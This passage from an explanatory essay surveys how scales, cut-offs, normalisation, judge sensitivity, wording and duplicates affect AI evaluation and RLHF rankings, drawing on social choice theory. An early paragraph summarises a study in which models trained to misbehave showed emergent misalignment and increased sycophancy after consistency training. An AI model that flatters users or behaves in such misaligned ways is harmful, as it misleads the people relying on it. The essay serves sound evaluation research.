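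The coherence cut-off can also change which model looks worse. Suppose 10% of one model's answers score below 30 for alignment, made up of 8% with a coherence between 50 and 70 and 2% with a coherence above 70. Another model has 6% below 30, all with a coherence above 70. The first model looks worse if only answers with a coherence above 50 are counted (10% to 6%), but the second looks worse if the cut-off is raised to 70 (6% to 2%). A check therefore has to vary the alignment and coherence cut-offs together, in a grid.

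Studies of rating formats suggest how wide a range of cut-offs to test. Agrawal and Mamidi found a largest average shift of about 8 points out of 100, which would justify testing cut-offs from 22 to 38. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's worst case was 0.93 points on a scale that spans 6, or about 16 points out of 100, which would justify a range from 14 to 46. These shifts come from other judges and tasks, so re-rating a sample of answers in a second format is a better guide. The evaluator also needs many answers at the lowest cut-offs, because a share of 2% in a sample of 100 is only two answers.

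A study's conclusion may depend on the direction of a change, its size, or both. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave and then applied seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. They classified each answer as misaligned or not and compared the rates of misaligned answers before and after. Two methods lowered the rate of emergent misalignment in about three quarters of runs, but all seven raised the rate of sycophancy more often than they lowered it.

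A tally of rises and falls uses only the direction of each change, so a different cut-off would affect it only where a fall became a rise or the reverse. If a rate fell from 12% to 8% at one cut-off and from 5% to 4% at another, the tally would be the same. The size of the change is less robust to the choice of cut-off, since the rate fell by four percentage points in the first case and one in the second.

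## What happens when scores are combined across people, judges or tests?

An evaluator who gives models several tests usually wants one overall ranking. Suppose model X scores 2 on the first test and 50 on the second, while model Y scores 4 and 40. The sum puts X ahead, 52 to 44. If the first test awards ten points per question instead of one, its scores become 20 and 40, and Y is ahead, 80 to 70. Y leads by 2 original points on the first test and X leads by 10 on the second, so Y wins whenever each original point on the first test counts for more than five points on the second.

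Applying the same positive affine transformation to all the scores doesn't change which mean is higher. Here the evaluator has rescaled only one of the two tests, which can change which sum is higher.

The geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of the product, gives the same ranking when a test is rescaled, but the ranking can change when a test's zero point moves. The mean is 10 for X and 12.6 for Y, and multiplying the first test's scores by 10 raises both by the same factor. The ranking depends only on the ratios between the models' scores. Y's score is twice X's on the first test, and X's is 1.25 times Y's on the second, so Y wins. Adding the same number of points to every score changes these ratios. If the original first test gives every model 10 extra points, the products become 12 × 50 = 600 for X and 14 × 40 = 560 for Y, and X wins.

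Pass rates have an obvious zero, but their geometric mean can still rank models differently from the geometric mean of their failure rates. Suppose one model passes 50% of one test and 90% of another, while a second model passes 60% and 80%. The second model has the higher geometric mean pass rate, 69% against 67%, but the first has the lower geometric mean failure rate, 22% against 28%.

### Why separate scales leave only a dictatorship

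Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences or judgements into collective ones, treats the same problem with people in place of tests. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which concerns rules that combine several people's rankings of three or more options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets it out, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

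- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- It ranks one option above another if everybody does.
- It ranks any two options only by how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- It does not simply follow one person's strict preferences whatever the others want.

Arrow's rules use only the order of each person's preferences. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds with cardinal utilities if each person has a separate scale. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains that comparing two options involves only two numbers per person. An affine transformation has two free constants, so it can turn those two numbers into any other two in the same order. A rule whose result doesn't change when each person's utilities undergo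 a separate affine transformation can therefore use only the order.

The two tests show how this leads to an impossibility. Suppose the rule treats both tests alike. We can rescale the second test so that X's 50 becomes 4 and Y's 40 becomes 2. X then has scores of 2 and 4, and Y has 4 and 2, so X and Y must tie. The same argument gives a tie whenever each model wins one test. Now add a model Z that scores 3 and 60. Y ties with both X and Z, so X and Z should also tie, but Z beats X on both tests. Without the requirement to treat the tests alike, the only continuous rules left rank models by one chosen test and ignore the other.

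### Which comparisons allow which rules

The way out is to allow some comparisons between people. Each kind of comparison narrows the admissible transformations and lets in more rules:

| What is comparable between people | Admissible transformations | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a separate increasing function for each person | one person's ranking |
| Levels ("Ann is better off than Bob") | the same increasing function for everyone | the utility at one position, such as the worst-off |
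| Gains ("Ann gains more than Bob loses") | the same multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each | the sum |
| Levels and gains | the same multiplier and constant for everyone | the sum, or the worst-off with ties broken by the next worst-off |
| Nothing, but each person has a true zero and all utilities are positive | a separate multiplier for each person | the product, with an exponent for each person |

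The last column depends on further conditions. Every row requires that a change benefiting everyone count as an improvement. The three middle rows also require the rule to treat people alike, and the first, second and last rows require continuity. The fourth also requires that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it and that the rule not always side with the better-off. In the third and fourth rows, other considerations can break ties between equal sums.

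If a score of 4 means the same on both tests, the worst-off rule compares X's lowest score, 2, with Y's, 4, and picks Y. Applying the same increasing function to both tests' scores doesn't change that choice. The sum works when gains are comparable across people, because adding a constant to one person's utilities changes every option's total by the same amount. The product works when each person's utilities have a separate ratio scale, because multiplying one person's utilities by a constant adds the same amount to every option's sum of logarithms.

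*Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) proves that products of this form are the only continuous rules for positive utilities. If utilities can also be negative, only dictatorships remain. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof of the second result.

If each person's score has a zero that separates harm from no harm, an evaluator can also rank systems by how many people they harm, without comparing how badly any two people fare. Counting the tests a model passes works the same way.

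Even when both levels and gains can be compared across people, the choice of rules is still quite restricted. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, imagines a rule by which utilities of 10 and 10 for two people are as good as 8 and 14. Halving or doubling every distance from 10 is an admissible transformation, so 9 and 12, or 6 and 18, must also be as good as 10 and 10 under that rule. An evaluator who accepts a small inequality between groups of users at this ratio of losses to gains must therefore accept larger ones too. Treating small and large inequalities differently requires a fixed reference point. With a true zero and a unit that everyone shares, for example, the evaluator can add up the square roots of utilities, which gives more weight to gains by people who have little.

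### Normalising is a substantive choice

Evaluators often try to make scales comparable by normalising them, for instance by setting the lowest score on each test to 0 and the highest to 1. The ranking of two models can then depend on which other models are tested, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a third model scores 0 on both tests, X's normalised scores are 0.5 and 1 and Y's are 1 and 0.8, so Y leads by 1.8 to 1.5 in total. If the third model scores 10 and 45 instead, X's are 0 and 1 and Y's are 0.25 and 0, so X leads by 1 to 0.25.

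Dividing each score by the maximum possible on that test keeps other models from influencing the comparison. If the tests have 10 and 100 points, Y leads by 0.8 to 0.7. But the weights then depend on how many hard questions each test's designers happened to include.

Normalising each person's ratings before adding them can erase a real difference in how strongly people feel. Suppose one annotator rates a safe answer 10 and a dangerous one 0, while another rates them 5 and 6. The safe answer has the higher total, 15 to 6, but if we stretch each annotator's ratings to run from 0 to 1, the answers tie. The tie is correct if the second annotator feels just as strongly as the first and merely avoids extreme ratings, but wrong if the second annotator hardly minds either way. We can't tell from the ratings which is true. Dividing by each annotator's standard deviation has the same defect, and it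 also magnifies trivial differences for an annotator who happened to see only similar answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a moral objection to treating everyone's best outcomes as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad. It isn't obviously fair to say that a modest person with a cheap diet is exactly as well off as someone who is satisfied only by caviar.

Other normalisations make other assumptions. The Borda rule gives each person's worst option 0 points, the next 1, then 2 and so on, and adds up the points. Roberts interprets this as a utilitarian's best guess when only rankings are available, since nothing suggests that one step is larger than another. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) proposes the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference a person can perceive, as a common unit. Someone who perceives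 ten steps between two answers then counts for twice as much as someone who perceives five, even if they don't care more about which answer is chosen. The amount people would pay is another possible unit, but it favours the rich.

### Benchmarks that escape Arrow's theorem

It is sometimes possible to combine tests without comparing their scales at all. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat each metric in a benchmark as a voter, and place one model above another if more metrics rank it higher. This uses only the order of the models on each metric. The usual difficulty is that majorities can form a cycle. On the formal logic questions in HELM MMLU, a version of a well-known knowledge test that also records efficiency, the rankings were:

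| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time taken | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles among sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects.

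Averaging each model's ranks prevents cycles, but the order of two models again depends on which other models are included. On the world history questions, Claude 3 Opus had a better average rank than GPT-3.5 among 15 models. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than any of the 15, GPT-3.5 moved ahead. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every combination of rankings, and real metrics may not produce every combination. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that each metric has one best point and ranks models lower as they get further from it on either side. The line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. Majority voting then has no cycles. With an odd number of metrics, the model at the median peak beats every other model. It beats any model to its left, for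 example, because the metrics that peak at the median or further right are a majority, and they all rank the median model higher.

Gordienko and colleagues proved that majority votes also produce no cycles under two other restrictions on the rankings. They then checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics in HELM MMLU. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. An evaluator can run this check before publishing a leaderboard. A failure doesn't prove that a cycle exists, because single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary to rule cycles out.

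Majority voting across metrics can produce a bad ranking even when the ranking has no cycles. For example, a model that is slightly faster and more concise than its rival but far less accurate wins by two metrics to one. Each metric also gets one vote, so the choice of metrics affects the ranking much as weights affect a sum.

### A change of units or a change in welfare?

The comparability theorems all require the ranking to stay the same under any admissible transformation of the numbers. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object that the numbers can change either because someone chose another unit or because people really became better or worse off.

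In their example, policy x gives two people welfare of 40 and 70, and policy y gives them 50 and 50. Suppose an evaluator compares total welfare unless somebody falls below a threshold of 30, and then compares the worst-off person under each policy. The evaluator picks x, 110 to 100. If everyone's welfare halves, x gives 20 and 35 and y gives 25 and 25, so the evaluator picks y. If the evaluator then switches to a unit half the size, the numbers return to 40 and 70 for x and 50 and 50 for y, although nobody's welfare has recovered. A change of unit shouldn't affect the choice, so y should still win. But a rule whose only input is the numbers has to pick x, as it did at the start.

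Morreau and Weymark propose making the scale a second input. The threshold is then 30 in the old unit and 60 in the new one, and the evaluator picks y in both. Sen noticed the problem in 1977 but did not propose a solution.

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, doubts that this remedy is clear enough. In Morreau and Weymark's framework, a scale includes an interpretation of its numbers, but it isn't obvious what that interpretation would be for welfare. Nebel instead defines rules directly on levels of welfare, without numbers.

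One such rule ranks outcomes by how many people are above some special welfare level and breaks ties by the welfare of the worst-off. It uses only the order of welfare levels, but an increasing transformation of people's actual welfare can change its ranking by moving people across the special level. Nebel compares this to a collector who wants only rocks above a certain hardness, a preference that makes sense even if hardness is merely ordinal. The invariance condition is therefore stronger than ordinal measurement requires.

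Nebel makes the same point about welfare with a true zero and a common unit. Consider a rule that adds up −e^(−v/λ) over everyone, where v is a person's welfare and λ is a fixed amount of welfare. If everyone has λ, the average score is −0.368. If half have λ/2 and half have 2λ, the average is −0.371, so the equal population is better. If everyone's welfare halves, the averages become −0.607 and −0.573, so the unequal population is better. A real change in welfare can therefore change the ranking, but a change of unit can't, because it rescales v and λ together.

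Nebel accepts that a theory that satisfies the invariance conditions is preferable, other things being equal, but denies that a theory must satisfy them to be meaningful. That seems right, and it matters for evaluation. If a model's average safety rating falls from 8 to 4, the model may have become more dangerous or the raters may have become stricter. The verdict on the model's safety should change only in the first case. The ratings alone don't distinguish the two cases, but evaluators could tell them apart by having the raters grade a fixed set of old transcripts alongside the new ones.

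### Annotators and judges who use scales differently

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tackles annotators who stretch or compress a rating scale, or who are generous or strict throughout. The method assumes that

rating = slope × reward + offset + noise,

where the reward comes from one shared reward model and each annotator has a separate slope and offset. Few annotators give enough ratings to estimate these well, so Raj moves each estimate towards the average for all annotators, and moves it further when it is less certain. If an annotator's own ratings suggest a slope of 20, the average is 10 and the annotator's data get a weight of 0.6, the estimate is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16.

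Raj tested the method on PRISM, a set of conversations that people from 75 countries rated on a scale of 0 to 100. With one slope and offset for all 1,394 annotators, the typical error in predicting a rating was 25.5 points. Estimating them separately for each annotator reduced the error to 23.7, and moving those estimates towards the average reduced it to 23.3, 8.58% below the error with a shared slope and offset. On PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, the reduction was 9.66%.

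The method left the accuracy of predicted preferences unchanged at 68.3%, because a positive slope and an offset cannot reorder one person's ratings. Most of the improvement came from learning how generous each annotator was, and that part remained even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information. The method also isn't reliable for every reward model, since it increased the error for two of the three that were built on Llama-type language models and trained to score coherence.

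Raj points out that adding raw scores from annotators with different scales distorts the total. But we can't tell from the fitted slopes how to correct it, since a steep slope can come from wide use of the scale or from strong feelings.

Judges that compare responses differ too. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge k a sensitivity γ_k:

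P(judge k picks model i over model j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(s_i − s_j))),

where s_i and s_j are the models' scores. If the gap in scores is 1, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 picks the better model 88% of the time and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 does so 62% of the time.

Ignoring these differences can put models in the wrong order. Suppose model A is 1 point better than C and model B is 2 points better. If the sensitive judge compares A with C and the other judge compares B with C, A wins 88% of the time and B only 73%, so A looks better than B. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove the bias. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the standard model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less and less often as data accumulated, while the extended model's intervals still contained them close to 95% of the time.

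Xu and colleagues prove that the choices determine all the scores up to a single positive affine transformation if at least two models differ and every sensitivity is positive. The scores therefore form an interval scale that all the judges share.

The model assumes away the problem of separate scales by supposing that all judges respond to the same underlying quality and differ only in how sensitive they are to it. If one judge values brevity and the rest value detail, the method treats the first as insensitive and gives it little weight. Xu and colleagues warn that γ measures agreement with the fitted ranking, not correctness. A bias that most judges share would raise those judges' weight.

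### One reward model for people who disagree

People often disagree about which response is better, but standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward model to all their choices. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that this model can prefer a response that lowers average utility. Suppose a new response raises utility by 1 for 70% of people and lowers it by 10 for the other 30%. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people in the first group choose the new response 73% of the time, and people in the second almost never do. The new response therefore wins about 0.7 × 73% = 51% of comparisons, and the reward model ranks it above the old one. Raising the loss from 10 to 1,000 would make no difference, because the second group already rejects the new response nearly every time.

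When there are more responses and utilities are linear in the responses' features, the fitted reward behaves like a weighted average of people's utilities. If the differences between responses are normally distributed, each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. People with strong preferences get less weight because their choices vary less. Someone who picks one side 60% of the time has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while someone who picks it 95% of the time has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05.

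The sign estimator fits a reward function to match as many choices between responses as possible, regardless of the size of the gap. It recovers the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, so that strong feelings in one direction are as common as in the other. People then split evenly between two responses with the same average utility, and otherwise a majority chooses the one with the higher average.

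The symmetry condition matters: in the example of the 70% and the 30%, the deviations are not symmetric, the new response wins 51% of comparisons, and the sign estimator ranks it first too. In simulations that used language models to imitate real survey respondents and did not impose symmetry, the estimator disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. That is a useful improvement, but it was measured on simulated people whose utilities the researchers could inspect.

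### Distortion

How much average utility can a developer lose by learning from choices alone? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion. For a given population,

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model.

The distortion of a training method is the largest value this ratio can take over all populations, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half of what was possible.

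A ratio of utilities depends on where zero is, so Gölz and colleagues require everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1. The usual assumptions are stronger, such as that each person's utilities run exactly from 0 to 1 or add up to 1. The weaker requirement lets a person who cares little have utilities that are all close together. Gölz and colleagues also assume that everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with gaps in utility multiplied by the same sensitivity α. This fixes a common unit, since two people who choose equally decisively must have equal gaps in utility. Argenziano and Gilboa's proposal is similar, but it uses limits on perception instead of noise in people's choices.

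Nash learning from human feedback avoids fitting a reward. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, allowing only policies within a set divergence from the reference policy. For large α, the bounds are:

| Method | No limit on divergence | With a limit on divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about α/2 | about α/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between about α and the order of α² | at least exponential in α, or unbounded |
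| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about α/2 | at least about α/2 |

In this analysis, RLHF and DPO have the same distortion, which is unbounded if the data collector can choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently.

The bound for Nash learning has a short proof. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

2·P(u over v) − 1 ≤ (α/2)·u − (2σ(α) − 1)·v,

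where σ(α) = 1/(1 + e^(−α)). Let u be a person's utility from the Nash policy's response and v their utility from the best policy's response. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least 0 on average. The right side must then be at least 0 on average too, which gives

best average utility / Nash average utility ≤ (α/2) / (2σ(α) − 1).

This limit is 1.08 for α = 1 and 2.53 for α = 5. People choose the best conceivable response over the worst 73% of the time with α = 1, and 99.3% of the time with α = 5. Distortion can be higher when choices are more consistent, because a person who nearly always picks the better response reveals little about how much better it is. If people never made inconsistent choices, distortion would grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, even under the usual normalisations.

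Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the limit if each person makes only one comparison, because developers can't tell whether a 60% win rate reflects mild agreement or strong conflict. If a person answered the same question many times, the developer could recover that person's utilities up to a constant. With utilities from enough people, the developer could find the best response.

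These are worst-case results, so they show that RLHF can fail badly on some population, not that it usually does. They also cover only one prompt at a time and take average utility as the goal, a goal that a developer who gives priority to the worst-off would reject.

### Distortion within groups

A good average can hide a bad result for a minority. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) study systems that know something about each user, such as saved settings, and can tailor their responses accordingly. If each user belonged to only one group, the developer could run Nash learning separately for each group. But when groups overlap, each new group can double the number of combinations, and each combination has few users.

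Their algorithm instead learns one policy that depends on a user's groups. With enough data, it achieves the limit above for every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group. The data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the limit on divergence allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

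Over the whole population, distortion can fall below 1. Suppose half the users value only the first of two responses and the other half only the second. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5, while one that recognises the two types averages 1, which gives a distortion of 0.5.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The algorithm's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. They calculated these figures by treating the ratings as utilities and averaging them, which assumes that two drinkers who give a coffee the same rating enjoy it equally.

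## Does relabelling, duplicating or redescribing outcomes change the verdict?

An evaluator who has settled on a scale still has to word the questions, choose which options to compare and decide which features of an outcome to record. Description invariance requires that these choices not change the verdict when the outcomes themselves stay the same.

Invariance to redescription is harder to apply than invariance to rescaling. If a scale is ordinal, the admissible transformations are exactly the increasing functions. There is no similar rule for deciding which rewordings of a question are admissible, so someone has to judge whether two descriptions are equivalent. This is easier for relabelling than for rewordings, duplicates or new features. Swapping the letters of two options doesn't change the options themselves, so an evaluator can ask about each pair both ways round. Reversing a rubric's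 levels ought to be just as harmless, though it shifts some judges' scores.

### Two wordings of one question

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a voting game in which everyone picks A or B. People who pick A always survive, and people who pick B die if fewer than half of all voters pick B. One wording of the game, called "guarantee", starts with the individual ("If you choose option A, you will survive") and then warns about B. The other, called "majority", starts with the group and says that if most people pick A, those who picked B die, and if most pick B, everyone survives. Each model answered each wording 20 times, always in a fresh session.

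The models picked B in 4.3% of answers to the guarantee wording and 68.8% of answers to the majority wording. Chance variation between runs can't explain this difference. The three Mistral models, for example, picked A in 59 of 60 answers to the guarantee wording and B in all 60 answers to the majority wording.

Suppose an evaluator treats B as a sign of cooperation. The ranking of model families then depends on the wording too:

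| Family | Picks B, guarantee wording | Picks B, majority wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% |
| GPT | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 38% |
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |

DeepSeek's models are the most cooperative of the 11 families under the guarantee wording and the least cooperative under the majority wording. Fitting utilities to these choices would give a different set for each wording.

Wang and Zhang argue that the wordings are equivalent, using a table that lists who survives in each case. But the table includes rules that the wordings leave out. The guarantee wording omits what happens to people who pick B when at least half do. The majority wording omits what happens to people who pick A when A wins, and what happens in an exact tie. Most readers would infer these rules, but a model that doesn't is answering a different question. Some of the 64.5-point difference may therefore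 come from what each wording omits, and some from what it emphasises.

Two descriptions are more clearly equivalent when the equivalence follows from arithmetic, as when a 60% chance of a good outcome is redescribed as a 40% chance of not getting it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, used this kind of equivalence to build 240 scenarios covering healthcare, finance, careers and education, and legal or consumer disputes. In each scenario, somebody is considering a risky step, and the prompt gives either the chance of success (the gain wording) or the chance of failure (the loss wording). Two annotators checked that the two wordings differed in no other way. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

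The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases overall, and the rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. An evaluator who counted only switches between "yes" and "no" would therefore conclude that these models are stable.

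A model can also answer an identical prompt differently on two occasions, so these figures need a baseline. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios as conversational requests and had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer every version three times:

| Answers compared | Share that differ |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the same wording | 7% |
| Gain wording and loss wording | 34% |
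| The same, with an instruction to look past the wording | 23% |
| The same, with both probabilities in every prompt | 7% |

Putting both probabilities in the prompt reduces disagreement to the level seen across repeated runs. This works like canonicalizing reward functions, which maps all equivalent versions to one before comparison. Zhang and colleagues point out that the resulting advice is more consistent but not necessarily better.

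A model's sensitivity to wording may also depend on how it is tested. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, re-ran classic psychology experiments on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The framing effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and was larger with invented content than with the textbook story. Zhang and colleagues found large framing effects without naming any experiment, so a result from one kind of framing test is weak evidence about another.

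Wording can change a model's rank even on tasks unrelated to risk. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) ranks embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, and varies the instruction each model receives. Every model in the study, including the one that normally came last, could rank first if it used its best instruction and its rivals used the least favourable ones for them. A developer could also benefit by changing only its own model's instruction, since one model rose from fifth to third when it used its best instruction and the rest kept their defaults.

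### People's ratings also move

People's ratings also depend on wording, so asking people may not settle which answer is right when a model answers two wordings differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched for equivalent prompts in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and found three pairs. In 16.7% of the 281 cases in which one person rated both prompts of a pair, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently phrased request for much the same thing.

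Ordinary inconsistency could account for part of this figure. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how much a person's ratings vary on repeats. In PRISM, which does contain repeats, one annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The figure also depends on a judgement about which prompts are equivalent, because Ghafouri and colleagues used an embedding model to find similar prompts and then decided from their content which ones meant the same.

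When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority view on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive ratings. High ratings could also produce the consistency, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who tests a model against human labels is using a standard that depends on the wording of the prompts and the choice of annotators.

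### How duplicates change a ranking

An exact duplicate adds no new outcome, yet it can change which option wins. Suppose people prefer response A to B 60% of the time, B to C 90% of the time and A to C 55% of the time. An evaluator ranks the responses by their average win rate against the others, and then adds two copies of B:

| Response | Average win rate, A, B and C | Average win rate with two more copies of B |
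|---|---|---|
| A | (60 + 55)/2 = 57.5% | (3 × 60 + 55)/4 = 58.75% |
| B | (40 + 90)/2 = 65% | (40 + 90 + 2 × 50)/4 = 57.5% |
| C | (45 + 10)/2 = 27.5% | (45 + 3 × 10)/4 = 18.75% |

B leads at first because it beats C so often. The copies make C a smaller part of the competition, and A overtakes B although nobody has changed their mind about any pair. A rule based only on head-to-head majorities would pick A with or without the copies, since A beats both B and C.

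If one Bradley–Terry scale described all the choices, copies could not reverse the order, because a stronger response would do better than a weaker one against every opponent, however many copies of that opponent were included. These rates don't fit such a scale, because the first two would require A to beat C 93% of the time.

Submitting copies of a model can improve a developer's place on a leaderboard even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that each copy collects its own votes, so its score has its own random error, and the developer benefits from whichever copy does best. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them submits five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. In simulations that treated the published scores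 on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) as the true ones, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy.

Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. No model may then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. If a developer submits two copies of a model, and the copy ranked first scores 1,400 while the other scores 1,420, the second score drops to 1,400. The extra copy therefore gives the developer no second chance at a higher score. The method doesn't require anyone to detect copies, but the proof covers only leaderboards with many models and many votes. A developer who misjudges its own models would distort the ranking, so one variant applies the developer's order only where the scores are too uncertain to separate the models.

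Duplicating prompts can change which model wins. Suppose model A beats model B on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of poetry prompts. With equal numbers of each, A wins 55% of the time. Duplicating poetry prompts until they outnumber coding prompts three to one lowers that to 47.5%. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who kept adding whichever model would get the highest Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses. The models increasingly specialised in the skills that the prompts over-represented.

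Their remedy treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks prompts that separate the models and two others pick models. They rate models at an equilibrium, where no player gains by switching, and choose the equilibrium so that a set of copies counts as one option. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends copy-insensitive ratings to games with any number of players.

Ignoring duplicates is right if one person pasted the same prompt a hundred times. But if a hundred users each asked for a poem, the number of prompts shows what people want from the model, and Zhang and Ranganath's requirement to weight prompts by how often they occur would count all hundred. An evaluator has to know where the copies came from to decide whether to count them.

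### Reward learning that tolerates near-copies

Exact copies are rare among responses to a prompt, but near-copies are common. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) count two responses as approximate clones if they are close under some distance measure, such as distance between embeddings, and every annotator values them almost equally. They call a training method robust if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes the reward learned for each existing response by at most δ. The added response's reward must also be within δ of the reward for the response it nearly copies. The definition assumes that the data contain the true choice rates, because a near-copy can add information when data are scarce.

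Standard reward learning fails this test. Suppose the data cover all pairs equally, and the fit includes a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared rewards. Procaccia and colleagues show that the fitted reward r then satisfies

W(x) = λ·r(x) + Ŵ(x)

for every response x, where W(x) is its average win rate in the data and Ŵ(x) is the average win rate that r predicts. Both terms on the right increase with r(x), so the responses end up in order of average win rate, and copies can change that order.

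In one counterexample, 40% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c, 30% rank them c, a, b, and 30% rank them b, c, a. Counting each response's tie with itself, a has the highest average win rate, at 53% to b's 50%. Adding a copy of c puts b ahead, 55% to 50%, because 70% of annotators prefer b to c but only 40% prefer a to c.

The weighted estimator of Procaccia and colleagues gives each response a weight w equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. It multiplies each comparison's influence on the fit by the weights of both responses. The rewards then follow the weighted average win rate,

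sum over y of w(y) · P(x over y).

Near-copies share a region, so they share its weight. If possible responses fill a square and the data contain three of its corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a response a tenth of a side away from one of the 0.375 corners reduces that corner's weight to 0.025 and gives the new response 0.395. The other two weights fall slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. In the earlier example, if A, B and C each have a weight of a third and the three versions of B split B's third, B stays ahead of A by 60% to 55%.

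Procaccia and colleagues prove that this estimator is robust if annotators' values change smoothly with distance. A near-copy then has almost the same choice rates as its neighbour and takes over part of its weight, so the function that training minimises hardly changes. The penalty makes that function curve upwards in every direction, so its lowest point doesn't move far.

They tried the method on responses to the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also played three types of annotator with different tastes. A second dataset added descriptions that focused on restaurants, similar to the ones about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. Under standard training, adding the restaurant descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. The rewards for all three topics stayed roughly the same under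 the weighted estimator.

This example uses one prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is. The method also needs a definition of distance and a space of possible responses. They got similar results with two choices of space, but distance is harder to choose. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" may have similar embeddings, but a reward model should not treat them as clones. An isolated response can also get a large weight because nothing else is near it, even if no model would ever produce anything similar.

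### The units of features

Many reward models use a linear function of features, such as

r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length.

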